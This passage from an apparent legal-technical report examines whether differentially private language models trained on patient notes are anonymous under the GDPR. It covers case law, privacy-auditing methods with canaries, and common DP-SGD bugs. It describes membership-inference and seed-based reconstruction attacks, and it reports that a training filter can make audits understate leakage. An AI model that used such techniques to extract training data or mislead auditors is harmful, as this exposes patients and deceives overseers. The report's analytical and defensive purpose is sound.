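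*OC* and the SRB case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the court requires the same interpretation of "personal data" under the GDPR. Under these judgments, data are anonymous for a holder only if the likelihood of that holder identifying someone is insignificant in reality. A holder who passes data on must also consider whether the recipients can identify people.

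### The contextual and simplified approaches

In its draft guidelines, the EDPB derives two tests for anonymity from this case law. Under the contextual approach, the company lists everyone who might access the data and assesses what each of them could find out, at what cost and with whose help. This follows the legal standard closely, but the company may overlook someone's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. The EDPB therefore recommends safety margins, since a leak elsewhere could give an attacker new information.

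The simplified approach, which ignores the differences between recipients, may lead the company to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB stresses that this approach is a voluntary precaution, not a second legal standard. A company can use it to show that its data are anonymous, but a patient cannot win a case merely by showing that the data fail it. She would have to point to means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

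Companies can combine the simplified test with the contextual approach. In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller finds that the demographic details in a medical dataset aren't enough to identify anyone on their own, but could be used to identify people if combined with certain additional medical information. The dataset fails the simplified test, so the controller uses the contextual approach and checks whether any recipient could get that information.

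Differential privacy seems to suit the simplified approach, as Brännvall and colleagues noted. The contextual approach could help a company whose privacy budget is too large to prove much. For example, the bound at ε = 8 allows for an attacker who knows every patient's notes except one. The company could argue that nobody outside the hospital knows nearly that much. This claim about people may well be true, but the company must support it with evidence, and it may stop being true after a data leak.

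### Why publication brings in everyone

The EDPB first asks for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. If the company intends anyone to use the weights independently, it has to consider everyone who can get them, which for a public file means anyone who might download it.

One of the EDPB's examples shows how much difference this makes. A research institute keeps a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and has deleted the original records. People who know these details about a patient, and know that she is in the table, could link her to a record. The institute accepts that the table might leak through hacking or human error. But it thinks a leaked copy is extremely unlikely to reach a patient's friends or relatives, so it leaves them out of the assessment.

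If the company published its weights, it would have to consider people like a patient's sister or colleague, who could download the model as easily as anyone else. A company that posts weights on a website for machine learning engineers also has to expect some downloaders to know how to run extraction attacks, just as the anti-fraud office had to expect investigative journalists to read its press release.

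The company also cannot rely much on misuse being illegal. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will break it. Some downloaders will also live in countries where EU law has no practical effect on them. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to attack the data, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

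Even if the company could not identify anyone from the weights, some downloaders might be able to. Under the EDPB's reading of *Scania* and the SRB case, the weights would then be personal data for those downloaders, for the transfer to them, and indirectly for the company. A software firm that downloaded the weights and could not identify anyone might still hold anonymous data, until it became reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could.

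The CJEU used the words "cannot be ruled out" about recipients with means that *reasonably* allow identification, and it said in the same judgment that a means does not count if the risk is insignificant. A differential privacy guarantee should therefore be enough if it leaves only an insignificant risk for every possible recipient, even though it cannot offer certainty at any ε above zero.

### A customer under contract

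The company could instead license the model to one business and keep the weights off the internet. If the customer decides how to use the model, the assessment starts with what that customer can find out. The EDPB gives the similar example of a hospital that sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the customer only processes data on the company's behalf, the assessment takes the company's perspective for both.

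The same model weights can have a different legal status for different customers. A firm that makes training software for nurses may know nothing about the patients. An insurer may have files on many of them, which it could combine with the model's output, as in the attack that Veale and colleagues described. If the model leaks enough information for that attack to work, it is personal data for the insurer but may be anonymous for the software firm.

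The contract would probably forbid the customer to try to identify patients, but the EDPB does not treat such a clause as a legal prohibition in the sense of *Breyer*. The clause can only supplement technical measures, and the company has to consider whether it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable. The customer's lack of expertise would also do little to support a claim that the model is anonymous. In another example, a business partner cannot carry out a re-identification technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique still has to be taken into account.

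The company also has to consider how likely the weights are to reach someone else, since the customer might be hacked, go bankrupt or sell its assets. Good security lets the company reasonably disregard many potential attackers, so a licensed model can qualify as anonymous with weaker guarantees than a published one. A mistake also does less harm, because the company can require the customer to delete its copy.

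This may tempt the company to train two models on the same notes, for example one at ε = 0.1 for the public and a more useful one at ε = 2 for the customer. The privacy budgets add up for anyone who has both models. The customer can download the public model, so the customer's total is 2.1. If the customer's model leaks, that becomes the total for everyone.

### Whether a guarantee against everyone settles the question

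Differential privacy gives the same ε and δ against every recipient. If the privacy budget is small, it hardly matters from whose perspective anonymity is judged. With a larger budget, the same guarantee means different things for different recipients, because it limits how far a recipient's beliefs can move and recipients start from different beliefs.

Suppose that 1% of the people in a region, and half of the hospital's patients, have notes in the training data. The table shows how sure each of three people can become that a particular woman's notes are in the data, if δ is ignored.

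| Recipient | Belief before seeing the model | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who knows only where she lives | 1% | 1.1% | 7% |
| A colleague who knows she is a patient there | 50% | 52.5% | 88% |
| A sister whom she told that the company used her notes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 0.1, none of them learns anything worth acting on from the model. At ε = 2, the stranger still learns little, but the colleague may become fairly confident. A company that chooses the larger privacy budget therefore has to consider who might download the model.

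If all the training notes came from a dementia clinic, a patient's sister who already knows that the patient's notes were in the data can infer the diagnosis at any ε. The EDPB's research institute dealt with this problem by arguing that nobody who knew whose data was in the table would ever see the table. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot make that argument, so for notes from a specialised clinic, it still matters for whom the model must be anonymous, even when ε is tiny.

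### The developer's copy while the notes exist

The company will want to keep the notes to train later versions. The EDPB says that a controller whose data are anonymous only for the recipients must still comply with the GDPR for those data. If the existence of the notes makes the company's own copy of the weights personal data, the company must therefore comply when it uses that copy, not only when it stores it. Publishing the weights is one such use, so it would presumably require a legal basis and an exception for health data, even if no downloader could identify anyone.

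The SRB judgment supports treating the company's copy as personal data. The comments remained personal for the SRB because it still had the information that identified who wrote them, and the company still has every patient's notes. The Article 29 Working Party's 2014 advice supports the same conclusion, since under it the company would have to delete the notes for its copy to be anonymous.

The EDPB's draft guidelines no longer make deleting the original data a general condition of anonymisation. They count processing as anonymisation if it produces anonymous data, "whether or not the original data is deleted", and accept that the result can be anonymous for the controller as well. They do not explain how this applies to a model.

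The SRB's codes also differ from the company's notes in what they can link to a person. Each comment sent to Deloitte was one person's opinion, so it related to that person whoever held it, and the code allowed the SRB to add the person's name. The company has no code that connects part of the weights to a patient. If differential privacy has kept nearly everything specific to a patient out of the weights, they contain nothing about her that the notes could connect to a name. Similarly, the EDPB's example "Green is a popular colour" does not become personal data merely because the pollster still has everyone's answers.

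The company can compare the model's output with the notes and might find a generated patient who closely resembles a real one. If the privacy budget for each patient is small, a model trained without her notes would have produced that output almost as often. The company learns nothing about her from the match that it did not already know from her file. If the budget is large, or protects only single notes, the model may have memorised one of her notes, and the company would be better placed than anyone to recognise it.

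This reasoning depends on keeping the training noise secret. Training software usually generates the noise from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random choices. If the company keeps the seed and the software settings, it can repeat the training and get the same weights. Someone who obtained the seed and all the notes except one patient's could add a guess at the missing notes, train again, and see whether the weights matched. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the attacker does not know the noise, so it gives no protection against this. The seed is the nearest equivalent to the SRB's table of codes and names, so the company should destroy it after training, along with any gradients saved before the noise was added.

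The company could also delete its copy of the notes, and the EDPB says that prompt deletion can count in favour of a controller that relies on legitimate interests for the earlier processing. The hospital would still be the best-informed recipient, because it has to keep its medical records and its staff can download the public model like anyone else. If access to the original notes were enough to make the weights personal data, under the rule on transfers no published model trained on hospital records could be anonymous while the hospital kept those records.

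That would be an odd result for a model that reveals practically nothing about any patient, and the EDPB's own with-and-without comparison supports the opposite conclusion. The better view is that the company's copy can be anonymous while the notes still exist, if the privacy budget is small and covers everything about each patient, and if nobody has kept the noise. The CJEU has not ruled on this, and a cautious company could prepare a legal basis for publication in case a court disagrees.

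### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission tried to write the relative approach into Article 4(1). Under its text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. The Commission also proposed that information should not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone. This would have narrowed the rule from *Scania* and the SRB case that makes data indirectly personal for whoever passes them on.

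The Commission would also have gained the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain recipients. The EDPB and EDPS opposed both changes in a joint opinion. They wrote that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. *When data relate to us*, from the digital rights network EDRi, warned that companies could escape the GDPR simply by claiming they could not re-identify anyone.

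The member states' governments removed the new definition from their first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026. Eleven national business groups protested in a joint letter that this would undermine one of the package's main simplifications (Business Federations from the D9+ countries, 2026). The governments' negotiating position of 21 October still keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

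During the negotiations, a Council of the EU working paper described a new Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26 into the binding articles and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. The opinion would include criteria for deciding when people other than the controller can no longer identify anyone. It could give developers more specific guidance without changing who counts as identifiable.

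Parliament had not agreed its position when White reported on the talks on 22 October 2026. It must do so before three-way negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's website *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Commission's definition could therefore still return in some form.

If it did, downloaders would benefit more than the company. For a software firm that could not identify any patient, the weights would fall outside the GDPR, even if the firm planned to pass them on to someone who could identify patients. The company has the notes and could recognise a patient's details if the model had memorised them, so it would still need a guarantee strong enough to show that the weights contain practically nothing about any one patient.

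## How to check that training delivered the guarantee

The ε that the company reports holds for DP-SGD as the proof describes it. If the training software samples, clips or adds noise differently, the reported ε may be wrong for the published weights. The weights alone do not show whether this happened, so the company has to check its code and test the model for leaks.

### Where real training departs from the proof

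Training often departs from the privacy accounting in how it picks batches. The usual accounting assumes that each note enters each batch by a separate random draw, so a note may appear twice in one pass through the data, or not at all. This is slow for large datasets, and graphics processors work best with batches of equal size. Many developers therefore shuffle the notes, cut the list into equal batches and work through them, so each note appears exactly once per pass. An attacker then has less uncertainty than the accounting assumes, but developers often still report the ε for random sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) casts serious doubt on this practice and presents a way to sample randomly from very large datasets.

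In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested 101 combinations of training settings from two earlier papers against a simulated attacker who controls every gradient. In two-thirds of the combinations, shuffling leaked substantially more than the ε for random sampling allows. One of the two papers did not mention that it used shuffling, and Annamalai and colleagues discovered this only by reading the code.

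The simulated attacker is unrealistically strong, so real image classifiers were also trained and attacked. With a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100, an attacker inserting one gradient into each batch showed that ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the same attack gave a lower bound of only 0.96. When the attacker could insert just one gradient in total, the lower bound never exceeded the claimed ε, so an audit using that attacker would have missed that the true value was higher than claimed.

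Some programs split the data into batches and then shuffle the batches. Annamalai and colleagues found this order in 290 public code files for ordinary training, or 2.6% of those they compared. If the company's notes were sorted by clinic, notes from the same clinic would stay together.

Mistakes in clipping and noise can do more damage. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined a published training method whose code divided the noise by the batch size once too often, so with batches of 4,096 images the noise was 4,096 times too small. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) describes a frequent error in which developers save memory by clipping the average gradient of a small group of examples instead of each example's gradient. If the group includes several patients, one patient's note can reverse the direction of that average. The note can then shift the sum by twice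 the clipping limit C, so the noise is only half as large as the accounting assumes.

The noise must also be unpredictable. According to *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), the standard example of DP-SGD for the programming library JAX reused a random seed for different groups of weights. If two groups receive the same noise, an attacker can cancel it by subtracting one group's noisy values from the other's. Limited numerical precision can also leak information, more subtly. A computer can represent only some numbers, so adding noise to 3 and to 4 may produce slightly different sets of possible results. A result that only 3 could have produced reveals the original number.

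Cebere, Erb and colleagues looked for such errors in 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations (*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, 2026). They ran each program on one dataset and recorded its noisy results, then ran it on a neighbouring dataset while forcing it to reuse those results. Any other difference between the runs had to come directly from the data. One program made two noisy calculations on the same column, each with a privacy loss of ε, but reported a total of ε instead of 2ε. Another could set its noise to zero. Several mishandled the value "not a number", which can pass through clipping unchanged because comparisons with it are often false.

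Cebere and colleagues also found a problem in Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD. It calculated the batch size from the exact number of training records, which is meant to stay secret under the privacy proof. This matters mainly for small datasets. A similar problem had been reported but left unfixed for more than two years. Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first error in each program they examined, so the programs may contain others.

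The table compares claimed values of ε with the lower bounds that attacks established. It includes a case from *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) in which a synthetic data generator scaled its noise incorrectly.

| Error | Claimed ε | Measured ε | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, settings of a language model | 3.00 | 12.73 | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Shuffling, settings of a classifier for photographs of places | 7.53 | 13.54 | Annamalai and colleagues |
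| Shuffling, settings of a classifier for small images | 6.24 | 6.39 | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Batching before shuffling | 0.1 | 1.00 | Annamalai and colleagues |
| Noise too small by the batch size | 0.21 | 2.79 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Wrong noise scale in a synthetic data generator | 1.0 | 2.03 | *What do you want from theory alone?* |

### How a privacy audit works

A privacy audit uses the definition of differential privacy in reverse. If a procedure has a given ε, no attacker can beat a certain combination of correct detections and false alarms. An attacker who does beat it proves that ε is larger. The basic version goes as follows:

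1. The auditor makes a canary, an unusual record that the model is likely to memorise, such as an invented note full of odd details.
2. The auditor trains many models on the real data, half of them with the canary added.
3. For each model, the auditor measures how well it predicts the canary.
4. The auditor guesses that the canary was present wherever the score passes a threshold, which is best chosen using a separate set of models.
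5. The auditor counts the correct detections (TPR) and false alarms (FPR), and calculates ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Tramèr and colleagues took a picture of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the picture and 100,000 without it. Their attack correctly detected the picture in 4,922 of the models trained with it and raised 174 false alarms on the others. If the claimed ε of 0.21 had held, an attack with that many false alarms could have made only about 216 correct detections.

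Putting the raw counts into the formula gives an ε of about 3.34. Some of the difference could be luck, so they replaced both rates with cautious limits, a TPR of at least 4.491% and an FPR of at most 0.274%. These limits give an ε of ln(0.0449/0.00274), or just over 2.79. The probability of getting the limits wrong by chance was below one in ten billion. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

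A failed attack would not have confirmed the claim. Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy must hold for every possible record, and they had tried the attack on only one.

### Auditing a large language model

The company cannot train a large language model a thousand times. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces how researchers solved this by planting many canaries in a single training run. The auditor writes, say, 2,000 canaries, adds a random half to the training data and leaves the other half out for comparison.

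Suppose the attack flags 150 of the 1,000 planted canaries and 20 of the 1,000 others. With a very small δ, the formula gives an ε of at least ln(0.15/0.02), or about 2.0. An auditor can get a higher estimate of ε from the same counts by assuming that the leakage follows the bell-curve model used for the full privacy curve. In that model, μ = Φ⁻¹(0.15) − Φ⁻¹(0.02), or about 1.02, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.5 at δ = 1/100,000. A claimed ε of 1 at the same δ would allow a μ of only about 0.27. These figures leave out statistical uncertainty, which is harder to calculate for a single run because all the canaries influence the same model.

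*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) shows how Google researchers now do this. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The original model wrote the canaries, with its settings adjusted to make unlikely words more common, so the texts were odd enough to stand out but still resembled emails. The researchers planted 3,000 canaries in the training data and held back another 3,000, then scored each by how much more likely fine-tuning had made it. They also gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and checked whether it could produce the next ten.

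One recommendation is to plant canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit tests the weights the company will publish. These canaries contain no patient's data, so making them uses none of the privacy budget. For a company that publishes only generated notes, Mitchell and colleagues propose training a second model on those notes and testing it for the original canaries. This can detect slight influences of the canaries spread over many notes, even if no single note resembles a canary.

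The gap between an audit's estimate and the proven limit depends heavily on the attacker and the model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30% of the limit under a broad range of assumptions, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. Audits of language models can fall much further short. In one setting, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated an ε of about 0.09 for a model with a billion parameters and a claimed ε of 5.

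Small budgets are hard to audit because the noise also hides the canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used a computer search to find canaries that models memorise easily. These often raised the measured ε several-fold, but the improvement was inconsistent at a claimed ε of 1. Large budgets are hard to audit because every audit has a highest ε it can measure. The noise error in the synthetic data generator was obvious at claimed values of 1 and 2 but invisible at 10. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) found that an older single-run audit also missed a noise error when the claimed ε was large, although a newer one caught it.

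Modi and colleagues show that a developer can make audit results look much better without strengthening the proven guarantee. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual examples during training. The proven limit on ε stayed the same, but a wide range of existing audits then measured an ε close to zero. They conclude that either the filtered training leaks less or the audits miss some of the leakage. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company's software removed the canaries, the examples planted to test for leakage.

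### What a failed attack shows

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence about how much a model depends on one person's data. Formal evidence, such as a proof of differential privacy, sets a limit that holds against every attack. Empirical evidence comes from trying attacks on the model. Indirect evidence, such as documentation of the training, helps people judge the risk but neither measures nor limits it. The list of evidence in the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 includes examples of all three.

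A failed attack may mean that the model leaks very little. It may also mean that the attack was weak, or that the tester examined too few records or reported only an average. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to treat an attack like a laboratory measurement and state three things about it:

- its detection limit, the smallest leak that it reliably finds
- its bias, meaning whether it tends to overstate or understate the leak
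- its uncertainty, meaning how much the result could vary by chance

A membership inference test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand illustrates the detection limit. If the company runs it on 1,000 patients' records, it should expect one flag even if the model leaks nothing. Three or more flags would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time, so at the usual 5% threshold the company would need four flags to conclude that the model leaks. It would have a 95% chance of getting them only if about seven of the 1,000 records were leaking, even if the test caught every leaking record. If the test caught only one in ten, about 68 would have to be leaking.

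| Records tested | Flags needed | Leaking records needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | about 7 (0.67%) |
| 10,000 | 16 | about 13 (0.13%) |
| 100,000 | 118 | about 36 (0.036%) |

A larger test can detect a smaller share of leaking records, but that share may represent more people. If the company has 30,000 patients and tests a random 1,000, a detection limit of 0.67% corresponds to about 200 patients. The company could then report "no leakage found" even if nearly that many patients' records were leaking.

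The tester's choice of records can bias the result. Tests on typical patients are a poor guide to the risk for a patient with a rare disease. The choice of comparison group can also cause bias. Brännvall and colleagues cite a study of eight datasets, assembled after models had been released, in which the training records differed visibly from the others. A method that did not use the model could tell the two groups apart better than the attacks under study. The company can avoid this problem by setting aside a random group of patients before training.

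Brännvall and colleagues want testers to establish these properties beforehand, on cases with a known amount of leakage. The developers of Anonymeter, a tool for testing synthetic data, did this by copying a known share of real records into a dataset and checking that the measured risk rose with that share. On two of the datasets, the measured risk for one of the tool's three attacks did not rise with the share. Other industries already have such rules. In the EU, for example, a screening test for drug residues in food from animals may wrongly pass no more than 5% of samples that break the limit.

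The comparison with laboratories has its limits, as Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge. An attack that works well on reference cases may fail on the company's generator. Planting canaries in that generator reduces this problem, because the share of them that the attack finds shows how sensitive the attack is on that model. Their paper reports no new experiments, but the arithmetic alone is a good reason to distrust a test report without a detection limit.

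### Evidence about a single patient

The likelihood of identification has to be insignificant for every patient, but attack tests gain statistical power by pooling many records. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack with a false alarm rate of 0.1% detected 4% of the training records overall but detected the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

The company could report separate results for the patients most at risk, or plant canaries that resemble them. It would still have to assume that the results for canaries also hold for real patients' notes. Measuring a false alarm rate as low as 0.1% for one patient requires on the order of a thousand training runs, and the result would describe the training procedure more than the published file.

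Suppose a patient withdraws her consent after publication and asks the company to erase her data. A test that found no significant leakage across all patients gives little evidence about whether the model leaks her data. A model retrained without her notes would need its own test. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained the model. Some of the remaining records that had been safe became exposed.

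Of the three types of evidence, only the formal proof covers each patient individually. A company that has a proof can use its audit mainly to check whether the software followed it. Canaries work well for this because an error such as adding too little noise affects every record, including the canaries. They are less likely to reveal errors that affect only unusual records, such as a bug that leaves a single extreme value unclipped. Finding those errors requires inspecting the code, for example with the method developed by Cebere and colleagues.

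### An upper and a lower limit

A valid proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. If the company proves an ε of 1 and its audit shows that ε is at least 0.3, the true value lies between 0.3 and 1. If the audit shows that ε is at least 1.4, after allowing for chance, either the proof or the software is wrong.

The two limits must refer to the same δ and the same privacy unit. A canary that appears once tests the protection of a single note. To test the protection of a patient with ten notes, the company could plant the same canary ten times. Mitchell and colleagues point out that invented canaries allow this without exposing anyone. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) plants 800 email addresses and phone numbers in six groups, repeats the items in each group a different number of times, and compares them with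 1,000 others that never appear in training.

The true value may be well below the upper limit, because the standard accounting assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every round of training. But the company cannot claim a lower value simply because it publishes only the final weights. Brännvall and colleagues cite an artificial training problem in which the final weights leak as much as the weights from all the rounds together, so no general proof of a lower value is possible.

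A low audit result therefore does not justify claiming an ε of 1 when the proven ε is 8. If the software was faulty, the proven limit no longer holds, and the audit alone gives no upper limit on how much the model could leak.

### After the company deletes the notes

Deleting the notes after training protects patients from a data breach, but it removes the data needed to repeat some of the tests. Once the notes are gone, nobody can retrain the model with one patient's records left out and compare it with the original, or check a new attack's guesses against the real training data. An authority could still read the company's old test report, but it could not repeat these tests with a stronger attack.

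Brännvall and colleagues therefore recommend testing before deletion, inside the secure environment that holds the notes. The test processes patients' data. In their reading, the legal basis for the anonymisation can cover the test, because the EDPB counts testing as part of anonymisation.

Destroying the random seed protects patients too, but it stops an auditor from repeating the training to confirm that the company's code produced the published weights. A cryptographic proof made during training could partly replace this check by showing, without revealing the notes, that the program followed its description. Cebere and colleagues caution that such proofs do not show whether the described method has the claimed ε.

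Because the canaries contain no patient's data, the company can delete the notes and still keep the canaries indefinitely, along with a list of which ones it planted. If someone publishes a better attack five years later, an auditor can try it on the same weights and canaries and calculate a new lower limit.

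## What a court would need in order to accept the claim

The company's proof and audit reports become legally decisive when someone disputes that the weights are anonymous. The GDPR has no procedure for declaring a model anonymous in advance. A controller that expects its processing to carry a high risk must consult the authority beforehand under Article 36, but the authority gives only written advice that does not bind a court. A judge will therefore usually consider whether the weights are anonymous after they have been published, when nobody can recall the copies.

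### Routes to court

The most likely dispute starts with a decision by a data protection authority. If the authority fines the company or orders it to stop distributing the weights, Article 78 lets the company challenge the decision in the courts of the authority's country. A patient can use the same article if the authority rejects her complaint or doesn't update her on it within three months. In 2023, in two joined cases about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that national courts must review such decisions fully, so the judge has to examine the evidence about the model and cannot simply defer to the authority.

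A patient can also sue the company without going through the authority. Article 79 allows her to do so in the country where the company is established or where she lives, and Article 82 allows her to claim compensation. To get compensation, she has to show an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. The CJEU accepts that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, but a purely hypothetical risk does not. A guarantee that leaves only a tiny chance of identification would therefore help the company contest both the infringement and the damage. Under Article 80, an organisation such as noyb can act for patients who ask it to.

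Any of these courts can refer a question about the meaning of the GDPR to the CJEU under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The national court then pauses its case, often for more than a year. People can keep downloading the model during that time unless the court orders an interim stop.

### Who has to prove what

Article 5(2) requires a controller to be able to show that it follows the GDPR's principles. The company was the controller of the notes, and turning them into weights was processing, so the duty covers that process. Whether it also covers the finished weights depends on whether they are anonymous, because anonymous weights have no controller. If the company has not kept adequate records of how it turned the notes into weights, the authority can penalise it without proving that the weights reveal anything about anyone.

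An authority can treat the publication itself as unlawful only if the weights are not anonymous. The GDPR does not say expressly who has to prove this. The company will argue that whoever alleges an infringement has to prove it. The authority will reply that only the company has the notes, the code and the training logs. It can also cite a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, in which the CJEU held that a controller sued for damages has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The data in that case were undoubtedly personal, so the ruling does not settle who has to prove whether data are anonymous.

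A workable approach would be for the company to produce its evidence first. The authority would then have to identify a specific weakness, such as a group of people the guarantee leaves out, an error in the code or a successful attack.

According to a footnote in the EDPB's draft guidelines, showing that the weights fail its simplified test would not be enough to defeat the claim of anonymity. This helps a company that licenses its model more than one that publishes the weights, because almost any capable attacker can download published weights.

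National law determines how convinced the judge must be. An Irish civil court asks what is more likely than not, while a German one must be firmly convinced, though not beyond every conceivable doubt. This standard of proof is easy to confuse with the legal test for anonymity, which is also about a probability. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that the training software worked, and that if it did not, an attacker could recover a patient's insurance number half the time. The judge might well accept that the software worked, but the remaining doubt still puts the chance of recovering the number at about 5%, however small the limit in the privacy proof. A court that wants the likelihood to be insignificant therefore needs much stronger evidence about the software than the ordinary civil standard requires.

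The court also has to decide which date matters. An attack invented after publication can turn anonymous weights into personal data, and the EDPB would hold the controller accountable for processing them from then on. An order to stop distribution depends on the present risk. For a fine, the court should consider what the company knew or should have known when it acted, because the CJEU allows fines under the GDPR only for intentional or negligent infringements. A company that relied on a carefully verified guarantee could therefore avoid a fine but still have to stop distributing the weights.

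### Alabama v. Department of Commerce

The US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama dealt with differential privacy in a dispute over the 2020 census. The law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that anyone can use to identify a person. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021), the Bureau used to withhold tables about very small groups, and in 2000 and 2010 it swapped some details between households. For 2020 it chose differential privacy, citing more powerful computers and the threat of reconstruction attacks.

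The state of Alabama, a congressman and two voters sued. They argued that the noise would give states false population figures for drawing electoral districts, and that this was unlawful at any value of ε. In June 2021 three judges refused to stop the Bureau, for reasons that had little to do with privacy:

- The statute on which the plaintiffs relied allows "any person aggrieved" to sue, and the judges found that a state is not such a person.
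- The congressman and the voters could use the statute, but the Bureau had not yet released the figures, so nobody knew whether the noise would harm them.
- The plaintiffs also complained about the Bureau's procedure, but they had waited about 42 months after it announced the method, and 27 months after it published its formal plan. The judges considered this too long for an urgent injunction.

Alabama's attorney general pointed out that the court had not ruled on the merits (Roll Call's *Rejected Alabama challenge could give Supreme Court a say on redistricting data* (2021)). The case was dismissed without prejudice in September 2021, which leaves the plaintiffs free to sue again (Loyola Law School's *Alabama v. U.S. Dep’t of Commerce II (Raimondo)* (2021)).

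Neither side in the company's dispute could cite Alabama's case against the Census Bureau as a ruling on whether differential privacy makes data anonymous. The judges mentioned the Bureau's view that the method protects people adequately, but they did not test it. Even a ruling on the merits would have been of limited use, because Alabama complained that the method added too much noise, while a patient would complain that it added too little.

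The Bureau fixed its final ε less than three weeks before the judgment, at a much higher level than in the trial data it had shown to the states. Knowing that it used differential privacy did not tell anyone how strong the protection would be. The Bureau also planned to publish some figures exactly, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in every census block. Exact figures have no finite privacy budget, so a judge assessing the whole release could not have relied on ε alone.

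None of the five CJEU judgments on who can identify a person dealt with differential privacy, so a national court in the EU would have to start from the general test of the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

### The fines on IQVIA

European authorities have more experience with companies that describe coded patient records as anonymous. In September 2026 the Italian authority, the Garante, fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* summarises the decision. Each patient had a permanent code, so anyone with the database could follow a person over the years. These codes, combined with details such as year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location, made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify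 them by reasonably available means.

Because the data counted as personal, IQVIA needed a suitable legal basis, adequate notice to patients and an impact assessment, and it had none of these. The Garante gave it 120 days to comply if it wants to continue. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the records themselves, independently of IQVIA and with safeguards that the Garante specified.

*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes how IQVIA relied in its defence on a k-anonymity assessment that gave a risk value of 3, which the company called low. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling people out. When a developer relies on differential privacy, a judge should likewise ask what the reported ε covers.

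The assessments came from a company in IQVIA's own group. The Garante treated this as a sign that IQVIA was in charge of the database. It would also matter to a court because an assessor from the same group is not independent.

Free text caused the clearest failure. Doctors had typed identifying details into their notes, the extraction software did not remove them, and IQVIA had not checked. As a result, the database directly identified about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300. The company making the anonymity claim trained its model entirely on free text, so it should expect a court to ask what its own filters missed.

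IQVIA also relied on the CJEU's judgment in the SRB case, under which coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The Garante held that IQVIA was more than a recipient because it had chosen and paid for the extraction software and owned the database. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, adds that the doctors got their practice software free in return for the records. A developer that arranges for a hospital to strip the names from its notes before handing them over could meet the same objection.

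The French authority also fined IQVIA €5 million over two data warehouses, according to CNIL's *Health data*. One of them drew on data from about 14,000 pharmacies, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. IQVIA's argument from the SRB judgment failed too.

Both fines concerned data in which each patient's records were kept separate under a permanent code. A model trained with a small privacy budget for each patient contains no comparable records, so the decisions are little evidence of how either authority would treat such a model. According to Hennis, IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal the Italian decision. If it does, an Italian court will have to examine how the company tried to prove that health data were anonymous.

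### Google's search data

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. The European Commission asked the EDPB about its draft rules for this sharing. In the reply, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), repeats that the overall risk of re-identification need only be insignificant in practice. The company could cite this in its favour.

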